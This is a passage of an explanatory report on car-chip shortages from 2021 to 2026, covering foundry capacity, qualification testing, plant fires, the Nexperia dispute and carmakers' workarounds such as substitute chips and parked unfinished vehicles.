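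Roughly two-fifths of that increase restored production that had fallen when carmakers cut their orders. TSMC said the planned output, 60% above 2020, was also about 30% above the pre-pandemic level, which means that 2020 output was about 19% below that level. TSMC used 2019 as the pre-pandemic year in May and 2018 in July.

The increase also came later than the headline figure suggested. Output rose only about 30% in the first half of 2021, so if 2020's output was split evenly between the two halves, second-half output had to rise about 90% from a year earlier to bring the full-year increase to 60%. Most of the extra chips would therefore have left the fab in the second half of 2021. Because a chip took six months or more to reach a finished car, many of them could not have done so until 2022.

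Even the first extra chips took half a year. Elektroniknet, a German trade news site, reported in April 2021 that car customers would feel the effect of TSMC's January decision from the third quarter. Had TSMC acted in November 2020, when Harman was already short of chips, relief would have come about two months sooner, but production and delivery would still have taken six months.

The change was small for TSMC. Its revenue from car chips grew 12% in the second quarter of 2021 but was still only 4% of the total, or roughly $530 million out of $13.3 billion. Shifting one or two per cent of TSMC's output to car chips matters a great deal to carmakers and little to most other customers, provided the right lines can make the chips. That helps explain why political requests could work. The requests came with no publicly known offer of higher prices, and Wei described TSMC's pricing as "strategic,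 not opportunistic", though the company was raising wafer prices at the time. Governments helped carmakers get chips sooner, which was possible because other customers accepted later deliveries.

### Contracts that reserve capacity

Buyers had learned how quickly they could lose their place in the queue, and they began to reserve capacity in advance. On TSMC's July 2021 call, Bruce Lu, an analyst at Goldman Sachs, said many of TSMC's customers had signed long-term contracts with other foundries, on pricing and payment terms that favoured the foundries. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, would not discuss terms but said the company was looking at ways to secure its customers' commitment.

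Burkacky and colleagues propose binding orders, including "take-or-pay" commitments, under which a tier-1 supplier pays for an agreed quantity even if it no longer needs the chips. Some chipmakers also ask for partial payment in advance. A chipmaker's decision to expand can also depend on such commitments. Mark Liu, TSMC's chairman at the time, said the company would consider new mature-node factories case by case, if the economics worked and customers made commitments.

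These contracts gave whoever signed first a stronger claim on the available wafers, leaving fewer for everyone else, but they could not increase the number of wafers produced in 2021. They also shifted risk to the buyer, who would have to pay for unwanted chips if demand fell.

### The memory shortage since 2024

In a newer shortage, chipmakers are moving capacity in the opposite direction, away from cars. The shortage affects DRAM, the working memory that holds the data a processor is using, and flash, which stores data when the power is off. Supplies began to tighten in 2024 and 2025, as companies building AI data centres bought huge quantities of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a type of DRAM stacked in layers beside an AI processor. HBM needs much more wafer area than ordinary DRAM to store the same amount of data.

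Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron together hold over 90% of the DRAM market, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China's DRAM push* (2026). After losing heavily on excess capacity in 2023, they were cautious about expanding when AI demand surged, so they moved existing wafers towards the buyers who paid most. *Global auto parts makers camp out in Korea* (Chea, 2026) reports that car chips make up about 10% of the three companies' production, and describes foreign parts executives waiting near Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants to plead for supplies. One Korean memory engineer asked, "Why would we burn valuable factory capacity making cheap chips for cars?"

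By January 2026, LPDDR4, an older type of DRAM common in cars, cost about 70% more than a year earlier, according to S&P Global (2026). Counterpoint Research, a market analysis firm, estimated that overall memory prices had risen about 50% in the last quarter of 2025 and forecast a similar rise in the first quarter of 2026. Together, the two rises would more than double prices in six months. Some buyers responded by inflating their orders, as carmakers had done in 2021 and 2022.

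Carmakers entered this shortage with far more chips in stock than many chip buyers had in 2021, when a few days' supply was common. Chea reports that about 150 days of inventory is typical, and Esther Lim, an analyst at Samsung Securities, estimated that carmakers held enough chips for six months to a year. In February 2026, Lim thought memory shortages might affect car production from the second half of the year, but did not expect a shock on the scale of the pandemic.

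In the spring, S&P Global found that buyers who accepted higher prices could still get supplies, and said it was "not a volume crisis yet". If supplies tightened further, it expected carmakers to favour their more profitable models and build fewer cheap ones, as they had before. By July, carmakers in China faced worse shortages as well as higher prices, according to *AI demand-driven memory crunch leaves smart cars exposed* (Huang, 2026). Smart cars, which use a lot of memory, are spreading quickly there.

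Supply is expected to be even tighter in 2027. In November 2026 Yicai Global's *Rising Memory, Chip Prices Eat Into China's Auto Industry Profits* cited data from the research firm TrendForce showing that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron had already committed most of their 2027 capacity, mostly to cloud and AI companies under long-term contracts. Other customers were getting only 60 to 70% of what they requested. If deliveries covered that share of a carmaker's actual needs, 150 days of stock would last about 12 to 16 months. Deliveries may cover a larger share of actual needs, because some requests are inflated.

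The brokerage CITIC Securities expects the shortage to last until at least 2027, with meaningful relief only when new capacity opens in 2028. S&P Global expects conditions to improve towards the end of the decade, and the chairman of SK Group, SK Hynix's parent, has said the shortage will last until 2030. These dates are years away because extra supply depends mainly on new factories.

As in 2021, the chips in a car cost far less than a lost sale, so carmakers can absorb a large rise in chip prices. Premium cars contained over $150 worth of DRAM in 2025, so a doubling of the price would add the same amount to the cost of each car. Barclays estimated that a sustained rise in memory prices might add about 1% to the cost of the parts in a Tesla Model 3 or Model Y. Carmakers in 2026 could therefore often keep their lines running by paying more, even though AI companies were outbidding them for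 most of the capacity.

The added cost is harder to absorb where profits are thin. Bosch estimates that higher prices for memory, circuit boards and ceramic capacitors (small parts that steady the voltage) could add CNY4,000 to 8,000 (about $600 to $1,200) to the 2027 cost of an electric car with some advanced driver-assistance features. The average new energy car in China, a category that includes electric cars and plug-in hybrids, sold for CNY154,000 in October 2026, and the country's car industry earned a 3.3% profit on sales in the first three quarters. At that rate, the profit on an average-priced car is about CNY5,100, so the increase could wipe out most or all of it.

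## Moving a chip to another factory

When a chip's usual fab is full or shut down, one option is to make the chip in another. McKinsey estimates that moving production to another site usually adds about six months to the four months or more that an established chip takes to make. Moving it to a different manufacturer typically adds a year or more, because engineers must change the design.

### Why a design does not travel

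Engineers design a chip for one manufacturing process. The foundry gives them rules, such as the minimum width and spacing of wires, and models that predict how its transistors will behave. Two processes sold as 40 nm may differ in supply voltage, wiring layers and transistor speed, so a layout that works in one may fail or run too slowly in the other.

The amount of rework depends on the chip. For purely digital circuits, software can generate a new layout from a description of the logic, though engineers still have to check that signals arrive on time. Analogue circuits depend on the exact behaviour of individual transistors, so engineers redesign much of the circuitry by hand. Microcontrollers with built-in flash memory are harder still to move, because foundries use different memory cells and the designer has to use those available at the new fab.

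| Step | Rough time | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting the design | Months for a simple chip, a year or more for some microcontrollers | Engineering |
| Making masks, the plates that carry each layer's pattern | Weeks | Writing and inspecting the plates |
| Running trial wafers | About 12 weeks | Processing and queues |
| Packaging and testing samples | Up to 6 weeks | Physical work and queues |
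| Measuring yield, the share of chips that work | Weeks, or another full pass through the fab | Analysis, then repeat processing |
| Reliability tests | 6 weeks or more | Fixed test hours |
| Approval by the tier-1 supplier and carmaker | Weeks to many months | Module and vehicle tests, paperwork, negotiation |

The times for wafers and packaging are the Semiconductor Industry Association's averages. The times for design, masks and approval are rules of thumb and vary widely.

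Some steps overlap, but trial wafers, packaging and a six-week reliability test must be done in sequence. Together they take about 24 weeks, close to McKinsey's figure of six months for a move that needs little redesign. If the first wafers reveal a fault in the layout, the fab needs new masks and another 12 weeks or so of processing. Better design software could therefore save time by adapting the layout faster and by making a second round less likely.

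### What a car chip has to survive

Chipmakers commonly test ordinary chips to JESD47, a general standard not aimed at use under a car's bonnet, according to Document Center's *Stress-Test-Driven Qualification of Integrated Circuits*. Car chips have to meet AEC-Q100, a standard from the Automotive Electronics Council. AEC-Q100 covers major changes to existing products as well as new ones, as Renesas' *Failure Mechanism Based Stress Test Qualification for Packaged Integrated Circuits* explains, and moving to a new fab is a major change.

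Power Integrations' *InnoSwitch3-AQ Family AEC-Q100 Qualification Report* gives the results for a family of power-supply chips. The tests included these:

| Test | Conditions | Parts | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating life | Running at 125°C | 3 lots of 77 | 1,000 hours |
| Early-life failure | Running at 125°C | 3 lots of 800 | 48 hours |
| High-temperature storage | 150°C | 1 lot of 45 | 1,000 hours |
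| Temperature cycling | −40°C to +125°C | 3 lots of 77 | 1,700 cycles |
| Power and temperature cycling | −40°C to +125°C, with power applied | 1 lot of 45 | 1,000 cycles |

No part failed any of the tests. A laboratory can run these tests at the same time on different parts, so the longest one determines the total time. Run together, the two 1,000-hour tests would take six weeks instead of 12. At two cycles an hour, the 1,700 temperature cycles would take five weeks.

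Other steps have to happen in order. Before temperature cycling and humidity tests, the laboratory soaks the parts in moist air and then heats them as soldering would. For one common class of package, the soak alone lasts eight days. If a chip has flash memory, the laboratory wears the memory by writing and erasing it many times, then checks that it still holds data.

A test of 1,000 hours is already a compressed version of a car's life. Heat speeds up many of the chemical and physical changes that make chips fail, and engineers estimate by how much with the Arrhenius equation:

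Acceleration = exp[(*E*/*k*) × (1/*T*ᵤ − 1/*T*ₜ)]

*T*ᵤ and *T*ₜ are the chip's temperatures in use and in the test, measured from absolute zero. *k* is Boltzmann's constant, and *E*, the activation energy, is how strongly heat affects a given type of failure. Monolithic Power Systems' *Automotive Electronics Reliability Testing Starts and Ends with the Mission Profile* uses the standard's example of a car whose chip runs for 12,000 hours at an average of 87°C. With the commonly used activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, an hour of testing at 125°C ages the chip as much as 8.6 hours in that car. The usual 1,000-hour test would therefore cover about 8,600 hours of driving, and covering all 12,000 would take about 1,400 hours, or just over eight weeks.

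Raising the test temperature to 150°C would cut the time to about 420 hours, or 17 days, but only if the extra heat didn't make the chip or its package fail in ways they never would in a car. The standard allows some trades of this kind. ASM International lists a storage test for one temperature grade that runs for either 1,000 hours at 150°C or 500 hours at 175°C, and an unpowered humidity test that runs for either 264 hours at 110°C or 96 hours at 130°C.

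Passing the tests does not show that a chip's failure rate is as low as carmakers want. If 231 parts run for 1,000 hours without a failure, there is 90% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 1%. Carmakers want no more than a few failures per million parts, and showing fewer than ten per million with the same confidence would take about 230,000 parts. According to a notice from the engineering body SAE International, extending this approach to such low rates is unfeasible in both cost and time.

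Carmakers rely on a fab's record with similar chips as well as on sample tests. Makers of military chips test more of their output. Slides by Lilani, Yarbrough and colleagues for a NASA workshop compare a 240-hour military "burn-in" with AEC-Q100's early-life test, which applies only to the first three lots and at later qualifications. Changing fabs resets much of the fab's record, so carmakers have reason to be cautious even when every sample passes.

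### Attempts to shorten approval

The most useful shortcut is to reuse test results from a similar part. onsemi, an American maker of car chips, did this in a change notice for one of its products. It apparently ran 500 temperature cycles on the product itself, but took the results of two 264-hour humidity tests and both 1,000-hour tests from a related chip. For the early-life test, which normally needs 2,400 parts, it relied on existing data.

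Reusing test results saves six weeks or more, but the chipmaker may be wrong that the two chips would fail in the same way. This is easier to judge when it changes a chip's package than when it changes the fab. After a move, lifetime data from the old fab are little use for judging chips from the new one, so the useful evidence comes from other car chips that the new fab already makes. A fab without such products has to start testing from the beginning.

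A carmaker can also accept parts provisionally while the long tests continue. If a fault then appears, the parts will already be in cars, and replacing a chip worth a dollar or two could mean recalling the vehicle. A carmaker losing thousands of dollars on each unbuilt car may still take that risk for a window motor but not for a brake.

A different approach, called robustness validation, is to test parts until they break, so that engineers learn how each type of failure develops and how much margin remains. The German electronics association ZVEI sets out this method in its handbook *Robustness Validation Semiconductor* (2015), which also describes an annex to AEC-Q100 that helps companies choose between the standard tests, longer ones and robustness validation. The method takes more analysis, and the first study of a new process may take longer than the standard tests. It should save time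 later, when a company moves a second or third chip to the same fab and already knows how circuits made there wear out. Software that predicts wear from short tests could help, though carmakers would want to see its predictions hold up over years of driving before relying on them.

### The fire at Asahi Kasei's fab

On 20 October 2020, as car orders were recovering, a fire broke out at the Asahi Kasei Microdevices (AKM) fab in Nobeoka, southern Japan. It burned for more than three days and brought down part of a ceiling. AKM was one of the largest makers of chips that convert sound into digital data and back. It also supplied carmakers, reportedly including Toyota, and other component makers. Abracon, whose timing devices contained AKM chips, warned its customers of delays, according to Evertiq's *Renesas steps up and lends capacity to AKM after the fire*. Such devices are also used in cars.

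AKM first suggested that it could restart the plant in about six months, according to *AKM Fire Update*, by the audio trade site Strata-gee. After six months, contractors had not begun removing the debris, and the cause was still under investigation. According to Asahi Kasei's *Process Safety*, the parent company released its report in September 2021, but the damage was too severe for investigators to identify the cause.

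Within two weeks of the fire, AKM was preparing to outsource production (SemiMedia, *AKM is preparing for outsourcing production*, 2020). In late November it began shipping finished stock that had survived at the plant. It also asked rival chipmakers to supply its customers with alternatives, and it approached other manufacturers about the parts that had no alternative (Evertiq, *AKM is looking to solve supply issues following the fire*, 2021).

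Production of the car chips moved to Renesas, a competitor. By late January 2021, Renesas had made the first samples at its Naka factory, north-east of Tokyo, and volume production looked possible from the spring. The samples came 14 weeks after the fire, while an ordinary chip usually takes 18 weeks including packaging, so Renesas must have given them priority or they must have needed relatively few steps.

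According to SemiMedia's *Nikkei* (2021), the work went to a Renesas line for 200 mm wafers, an older size, that had spare capacity and already made other car chips. Most possible partners lacked these advantages at the time. AKM could avoid the queues at fuller fabs, and its customers may have been readier to trust a line that had made chips for cars. The reports describe a plan, though, and it is unclear when volume production began. Renesas had its own fire at Naka in March, which may have disrupted the schedule.

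AKM's audio customers waited much longer. A year after the fire, outside manufacturers were making some of its products, according to Evertiq's *AKM provides an update on its fire damaged fab* (2021). StereoNET's *AKM Resumes Production With New VELVET SOUND Branding Following Factory Fire* (2022) reported that samples of 13 new audio chips followed in January 2022, with mass production scheduled for the third quarter. Mass production of two other converters was scheduled for the second quarter, according to audioXpress' *AKM Develops Advanced Velvet Sound AK4493S and AK4490R* (2022). The new audio chips thus reached the sample stage about 15 months after the fire and were due in volume 17 to 23 months after it.

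These seem to have been new designs, not exact copies of the old chips. *AKM Fire Update 3* (Ted, 2022) reports that AKM's former flagship converter, the AK4499, returned as the AK4499EX, with samples in the second quarter of 2022. AKM said that a new wiring technique suppressed noise caused by the manufacturing process. Such a change would make sense for an analogue design moving to an unfamiliar fab, though AKM presented it as an improvement in sound.

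The older versions apparently went out of production. In *AKM makes the best DACs*, a forum contributor, erik_squires, quotes a trade report that lists four such models, including the AK4499. AKM's customers therefore had to redesign their own products. The maker of the Moonriver 404 Reference, a Swedish amplifier, lost the chips for its optional converter module and later replaced them with a rival's part. Stereophile's *The Moonriver 404 Reference Integrated's new DACs* (2022) describes the two new versions of the module. The change took about a year, even though the company did not have to satisfy a carmaker.

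In early 2022 AKM had still not decided whether to rebuild and had moved the plant's employees to other jobs, according to Evertiq's *AKM is still puzzled by the fire from 2020* (2022). Asahi Kasei had already booked a ¥22.3 billion (roughly $200 million) loss from the fire (ICIS, *Japan’s Asahi Kasei FY2020 net profit falls on weak materials business*, 2021).

### What a second source is worth

A customer that had approved a rival's chip before the fire could have switched in the time a delivery took. Kanungo, Mubarik and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Interactions Between Chip Architecture and Uncertainties in Semiconductor Supply and Demand*, modelled the value of such alternatives for a firm selling processors of three sizes. When each chip could serve only one type of demand, realistic swings in supply and demand cut the firm's profit by more than three-quarters. Spreading production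 across sources whose supplies did not all rise and fall together removed nearly half of the loss from supply swings. Cars use a much wider mix of chips, so the percentages may not apply to carmakers, but they too would lose less if their sources did not all run short together.

A second source also costs money even in years without a shortage. Someone has to design the chip twice or find a close equivalent, pay for two sets of tests and split the order, which usually raises both makers' prices. Carmakers often judged this too expensive for complex microcontrollers. It should have cost very little for diodes and single transistors, because many companies sell nearly identical ones. A dispute in the autumn of 2025 tested that expectation.

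### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese group Wingtech, makes more than 100 billion transistors, diodes and simple logic chips a year, many of which cost only a few cents. Its main wafer fabs are in Hamburg and Manchester, but before the dispute it packaged about 70% of its European output in China, mostly in Dongguan.

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to gain a veto over Nexperia's decisions, saying it feared Europe would lose production and know-how. On 4 October China's commerce ministry barred exports of Nexperia products from China. An Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, on 7 October. Nexperia's European fabs still worked, but most of their chips had to pass through China.

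Nexperia told carmakers on 10 October that it could no longer guarantee deliveries. ACEA, the European carmakers' association, said the following week that existing stocks would last only a few weeks, but that approving new suppliers for specific parts and increasing their output would take several months. Honda stopped its plant in Celaya, Mexico, on 28 October, and also cut production in the United States and Canada. The tier-1 supplier Bosch shortened working hours at its electronics plant in Salzgitter, Germany.

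Diplomacy eased the ban. China began to grant exemptions after President Trump met President Xi on 30 October, and some shipments resumed around 7 November, about five weeks after the ban began. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November.

The ban lasted five weeks, but a standard reliability test takes 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. A chipmaker that began testing a new part on the day of the ban would have finished on 15 November, so during the ban carmakers could use only substitutes that had already passed. Nexperia's rivals already sold many transistors and diodes that met AEC-Q101, the standard for those parts. For these, a tier-1 supplier could skip the stress tests, compare the electrical limits, check that the new part fitted the same place on the circuit board, test the finished module and ask the carmaker to sign off.

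This work takes weeks for one part in one module. Nexperia's parts were in many modules, and suppliers had to repeat the work for each one, often after first finding out which modules contained them. As in 2021, carmakers had trouble tracing parts beyond their direct suppliers. Because a missing diode stops production of a module just as a missing processor does, a supplier that had replaced 95% of its Nexperia parts could still have nothing to ship.

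Volume was the other obstacle. Rivals had more spare capacity than in 2021 because demand for car chips had been weak, but their finished stock could not cover all of Nexperia's customers at once. By the 18-week estimate, an ordinary chip that a rival started in early October would have been ready in early February. A diode needs fewer steps, so some extra supply may have arrived before the end of the year. Sellers had little reason to keep a large stock of parts that earned a few cents each, although a year's supply would have protected a carmaker at very little cost.

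Replacing an individual part probably took less time in 2025 than in 2021, because substitutes already existed and nobody had to rewrite software for them. ACEA put it at several months, compared with the year or more McKinsey gives for moving a chip to another manufacturer. There are no public figures on how many modules suppliers switched or how quickly. The short stoppages of 2025 are weak evidence of fast replacement, since shipments of the original parts resumed before most new approvals could have finished. Honda, which had as strong a reason to hurry as any carmaker, announced further stoppages for lack of chips at plants in China and Japan around the new year, three months after the ban.

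The split between Nexperia's European and Chinese units outlasted the export ban. In February 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered a formal investigation of the company and kept Zhang suspended. The European side had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan in late October 2025, saying that the Chinese unit had not met its payment terms, and it told customers that it could not vouch for the quality of parts packaged there. The Chinese unit turned to Chinese wafer makers. Carmakers need to qualify a Nexperia diode made from a Chinese wafer as they would any chip from a new fab.

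## Building cars with different chips or fewer of them

Moving a chip's production to another factory usually takes six months or more. A carmaker can sometimes act sooner by changing the car to work with an available chip or without the chip. In 2021 Tesla rewrote the software for some replacement chips within weeks. General Motors and Ford kept assembling vehicles that lacked chips and finished them later. These measures were quick because they relied on chips that already existed or were already on order.

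### What ties a car to one microcontroller

A microcontroller sits on the circuit board of a module, such as the unit that controls the brakes. Each of the chip's metal contacts, or pins, has a particular job, such as taking in power, reading a sensor or exchanging messages with the rest of the car, so a chip with a different pin layout needs a new board.

The module also runs firmware, the software that operates the chip's hardware directly. Some of this code will run on another chip with little change. But the parts that control timers, sensor inputs and communication circuits depend on the particular chip, so programmers have to rewrite them and check that the module still reacts in time.

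Safety rules add to the work of changing a chip. ISO 26262, the international safety standard for car electronics, grades functions by how dangerous a failure would be. Braking and steering usually get the strictest grade, and chips for them often have two processor cores that run the same program and compare results. A supplier that changes such a chip has to show again that the module detects faults and responds safely. The new chip must also have passed the qualification tests for car chips.

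How much of this a swap involves depends on how similar the two chips are:

| Replacement chip | Circuit board | Firmware | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family and pin layout, more memory | Unchanged | Few or no changes | Check of the module |
| Different family, same maker | Usually new | Hardware-specific parts rewritten | Module and vehicle |
| Different maker | New | Hardware-specific parts rewritten, often with new programming tools | Module and vehicle, plus approval of a new supplier |

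### Tesla's replacement chips

Tesla made some of the hardest substitutions, switching to new microcontrollers and writing firmware for chips from new suppliers. Its *Q1 2021 Update* (2021), a letter to shareholders, attributes the company's progress through the shortage "in part" to making this switch very quickly. The only count is in Tesla's *Q2 2021 Update* (2021), which describes engineers still designing, developing and validating "19 new variants of controllers" that July. Both electrical engineers and programmers were working on them, so a "controller" may mean a whole circuit board. Tesla did not say how many chips it replaced or how many of the 19 variants went into cars.

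Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said on Tesla's *TSLA Q2 2021 Earnings Call* (2021) that the company had written firmware for substitute chips "in a matter of weeks". Herbert Diess, then chief executive of Volkswagen, said one such rewrite took two to three weeks, according to GDN Online. Diess was trying to persuade his own managers that Volkswagen needed faster decisions and less bureaucracy, so he had a reason to pick a striking example. Both times cover only the software. Tesla also had to find the chips, fit them into the vehicle and test the result. The whole programme took months. It had begun by the first quarter, and 19 variants were still unfinished in July.

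Tesla delivered about 936,000 cars in 2021, 87% more than in 2020, and has never said how much of that growth came from the new chips. Much of it came from factories that were already expanding. Tesla delivered 180,667 cars in the last quarter of 2020, before the shortage began to stop assembly lines. Keeping up that rate through 2021 would have brought deliveries to about 723,000, enough for roughly half of the year's growth. Most of the other half came from increased production at the Shanghai factory and record production at the one in Fremont, California.

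The new chips helped keep those factories supplied. In 2021, carmakers as a whole lost production equal to about a tenth of a normal year's output. If Tesla had lost a tenth of its output, it would have built about 94,000 fewer cars, or a fifth of its growth. This is only a rough estimate of how many cars the substitutions saved. The true number could be much higher, because one missing controller can stop a whole line, or lower, because Tesla had other advantages over its rivals.

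Tesla's own reports show that the chip shortage held back its production, although Qatar Tribune's *Why Tesla soared as other automakers struggled to make cars* describes its sales as "unhindered" by the crisis. Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y lines ran at no more than about 86% of their installed capacity in the second quarter of 2021. Its *Form 8-K* (2021), filed in October, lists chip shortages, congested ports and rolling blackouts among the reasons its factories could not run at full speed. In its *Form 8-K* (2022), filed the following January, Tesla called its supply chain the main limit on output and expected that to last through 2022.

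Some of Tesla's other products did worse. The shortage delayed production of the Powerwall, its home battery, according to Fortune (2021). Tesla also postponed its Semi truck to 2022, partly because of supply problems and a lack of battery cells.

### Why other carmakers could not do the same

Tesla writes its own software, so when it could not get a chip, the people who understood the code worked at the same company as the parts buyers. Most large carmakers relied on tier-1 suppliers, which owned the firmware and often dealt with the chipmakers too. To change a chip, a carmaker had to ask the supplier to redesign the module, agree with it on who would pay, and approve the result. A supplier with several carmakers as customers might have to go through this with each of them while all of them wanted help.

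Tesla also had fewer modules to change. The Model 3 and Model Y made up almost all of its sales. It offers fewer options than most carmakers, and a small number of central computers run many of its cars' functions. "Tesla has fewer boxes," the analyst Phil Amsrud told Qatar Tribune. A carmaker with dozens of models could put the same effort into one replacement and keep a much smaller share of its production running.

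Tesla's smaller size and the timing of its orders also helped. Volkswagen and Toyota each build more than ten million vehicles in a good year, so a batch of spare chips that would supply Tesla for months might last them a few weeks. Tesla also grew throughout the second half of 2020, while other carmakers were slow to restore the orders they had cut. Some of its advantage in 2021 therefore came from having ordered enough chips in time, and rivals could not have gained that part of the advantage later by hiring programmers.

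### Leaving parts out and finishing cars later

Carmakers that could not replace a chip could sometimes sell the car without it. In March 2021 General Motors began building some pickup trucks without a fuel-management module, which reduced their fuel economy by about one mile per gallon. Stellantis fitted some Peugeots with analogue speedometers instead of digital ones. That November General Motors dropped heated seats from many models and promised to fit some of the missing parts later. Tesla delivered some cars without USB ports or Bluetooth chips and removed the lumbar support from the front passenger seat, according to Reuters' *How Tesla weathered global supply chain issues that knocked rivals*.

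Reuters also counts the removal of radar sensors among the changes that made Tesla's cars simpler to build. Tesla said it removed them because it had collected enough data for its driver-assistance software to rely on cameras. Both explanations could be true, but the removal is weak evidence of how quickly a carmaker can redesign a car in a shortage, because Tesla had already been planning it.

A carmaker can finish more cars by leaving out a part that is in short supply. If a plant has enough seat-heater chips for 70,000 cars and enough of everything else for 90,000, it can finish another 20,000 cars without seat heaters. This works only for optional features, and many of the scarce chips were in modules that a car cannot legally or safely do without.

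Carmakers also built vehicles without some of their chips and parked them until the chips arrived. General Motors completed and sold more than 80,000 such vehicles in the last quarter of 2021, according to Fortune (2022), and its finance chief told investors he expected chip supply to keep improving through 2022. At the end of June 2022, however, the company was holding about 95,000 more unfinished vehicles, most of them built that month, according to Fox Business' *GM supply chain disruptions hit Q2 US vehicle sales* (2022). Its American sales for the quarter were 582,401, down 15%, or about 103,000. The number of parked vehicles nearly equaled that drop, though many of those built in June would not have reached a buyer before the quarter ended even if they had been complete.

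GM (2022) expected to finish and sell its parked vehicles over the second half of the year. In October it reported that it had completed and shipped nearly 75% of them in the third quarter. Ford, which had parked trucks at the Kentucky racetrack, said in September 2022 that it would end the month with 40,000 to 45,000 vehicles waiting for parts. It planned to finish them by the end of the year. So most of GM's parked vehicles waited a few months, and Ford expected a similar delay.

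Whether parking unfinished cars raises total output depends on later chip supply. Suppose a plant can assemble 10,000 cars a week but gets chips for only 6,000 a week for ten weeks. If it then gets chips for 14,000 a week for the next ten, it can finish 200,000 cars by assembling at full speed throughout and parking those that lack chips. If it built only as many cars as it could complete, it would finish 60,000 in the first period and 100,000 in the second, which is 40,000 fewer in total. But if supply only returns to 10,000 chips a week, the plant finishes 160,000 cars either way, and the parked cars remain unfinished.

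### The most profitable models first

Carmakers still short of chips generally put those they had into expensive models, as S&P Global Mobility described. This can reduce the number of vehicles built. Suppose a truck needs three units of a scarce chip and earns $12,000 in profit, while a small car needs one and earns $2,000. With 100,000 chips, the carmaker can build about 33,000 trucks and earn $400 million, or 100,000 cars and earn $200 million.

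The numbers are invented, but the results of 2021 fit the pattern. General Motors sold fewer vehicles than in 2020 and still reported a record adjusted operating profit of $14.3 billion. Both chip allocation and higher prices contributed to that profit. Automakers could not always finish the expensive models they prioritized. Most of the vehicles Ford had parked unfinished in September 2022 were high-margin trucks and SUVs.

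Tesla raised the price of one version of the Model Y by 18% in 2021, according to Reuters, but its average selling price in the third quarter was 6% lower than a year earlier because it sold more of its cheaper models. Its growth therefore did not come from concentrating on its most expensive cars.

### Chips that can do more than one job

Tesla's experience shows that a shortage does less damage when several chips can do the same job. Kanungo and colleagues tested this idea with the same model they used to value second sources. In the model, a processor seller must order chips before it knows how many will arrive or how many customers will want. When it cannot supply a customer, it loses the sale and pays a penalty equal to the price. Without interchangeable chips, the largest swings they modelled cut average profit by 54% when only demand varied, 63% when only supply varied, and 93% when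 both did.

They then tested several ways to make the chips more interchangeable:

- **Adaptation:** the firm switches off some cores in a large chip and sells it as a smaller one.
- **Composition:** it makes small pieces, or chiplets, and joins them into larger chips. It does this either before it knows demand, as is usual today, or afterwards.
- **Two suppliers:** it adds an independent second source for every chip.

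The table gives the share of lost profit that each recovers:

| Design change | Only demand varies | Only supply varies | Both vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | 22.2% | 0% | 8.6% |
| Composition before demand is known | 4.4% | 12.2% | 4.2% |
| Composition after demand is known | 39.4% | 11.0% | 22.1% |
| Composition and adaptation together | 39.6% | 12.2% | 24.3% |
| Two suppliers | not reported | 49.3% | 24.0% |
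| Two suppliers and adaptation | not reported | 49.3% | 29.3% |

The paper's own summary gives a lower figure, up to 33%, for composition after demand is known, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

The most relevant result for carmakers is that adaptation recovers none of the loss from supply swings when supplies of all three chips rise and fall together. A large chip can replace a small one but not the reverse, and when all three are short, there are no spare large chips to use. If each type comes from a different supplier, adaptation recovers 23.7% of the loss, because one type may be plentiful while another is scarce. Similarly, a microcontroller with extra memory can usually replace a smaller one, but only if the larger one is available.

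The model leaves out much of what made it hard for carmakers to substitute chips. It assumes that adapting a chip costs nothing, but a carmaker has to pay for firmware, boards and tests. It also measures a chip seller's profit, which is a poor guide to how many cars carmakers could have completed with a given supply of chips.

### How many extra cars

Interchangeable chips raise total car output when one type is short and another is left over. Suppose two carmakers each want to build 100,000 cars, one using chip A and the other chip B, with one chip per car. If chipmakers can supply 70,000 of A and 130,000 of B, and neither carmaker can switch, they build 170,000 cars and 30,000 of chip B go unused. If the first carmaker can use either chip, they build 200,000. But if only 70,000 of each chip are available, they build 140,000 either way, and the first carmaker can gain only by taking chips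 the other needs.

In 2021, carmakers that switched chips were probably using some spare supply and taking some chips that other buyers wanted. Some chips were much scarcer than others, so switching to the more available ones could help. But the fabs that made mature-node chips were nearly full, and another buyer would often have wanted a substitute made on the same production lines. Tesla did not name the chips it switched to, so we can't tell how many were spare. Even if all of them were, the effect on the industry was small, because Tesla's entire growth in 2021, about 436,000 cars, equals less than 5% of the 9.5 million vehicles that S&P Global Mobility counts as lost that year.

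If every carmaker could have rewritten its firmware in three weeks, they would all have been looking for the same spare chips. The first to switch would have gained most, and the rest would have waited for fabs to make more. Fast engineering would still have helped carmakers use up the spare chips sooner and order whichever chips had the shortest lead times.

Some carmakers have since tried to make it easier to switch chips. Markus Schäfer, a member of Mercedes-Benz's management board, told Qatar Tribune that the company would write its own software and use more standardised chips in coming models, not "one thousand different chips." Carmakers usually make changes like these when they design a new model, which takes several years, so the changes could do little for cars already in production during the shortage.

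## Repairing damaged plants and building new ones

In 2021 chipmakers were trying to restart plants that fire and frost had shut down, and to build new ones. Both jobs require a company to prepare a clean room (a hall with filtered air where it processes wafers), obtain and install the machines, tune the process until enough chips work, and wait for the first wafers to come through. Renesas completed these steps in about four months after its fire. TSMC took more than three years to go from announcing a plant in Kumamoto, in southern Japan, to volume production.

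### The fire at Renesas' Naka plant

At 2:47 a.m. on 19 March 2021, a copper-plating machine caught fire in the N3 building at Naka, where Renesas makes chips on 300 mm wafers. Firefighters had put the fire out by 8:12 a.m. Renesas' *UPDATE 3* (2021) reports that it burned 600 square metres, about 5% of the first-floor clean room, and 11 machines, about 2% of the building's total. The building was sound, but smoke had spread through the clean room. The second floor was undamaged but could not produce anything by itself, because wafers travel between the two floors.

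Carmakers had reason to worry because about two-thirds of the line's chips went into cars, according to Kelly's *Japan calls for Renesas help from equipment makers at home and overseas*. Renesas also had about 30% of the global microcontroller market, according to The Japan Times (2021).

By 30 March inspectors had found 12 more affected machines on the Renesas line, for a total of 23. Asia Business Daily's *Concerns Over Prolonged Car Semiconductor Supply Shortage Due to Renesas Fire* reports that the line had about 550 machines, so roughly 4% were affected.

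| Date in 2021 | Days after the fire | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 9 April | 21 | Clean room running again |
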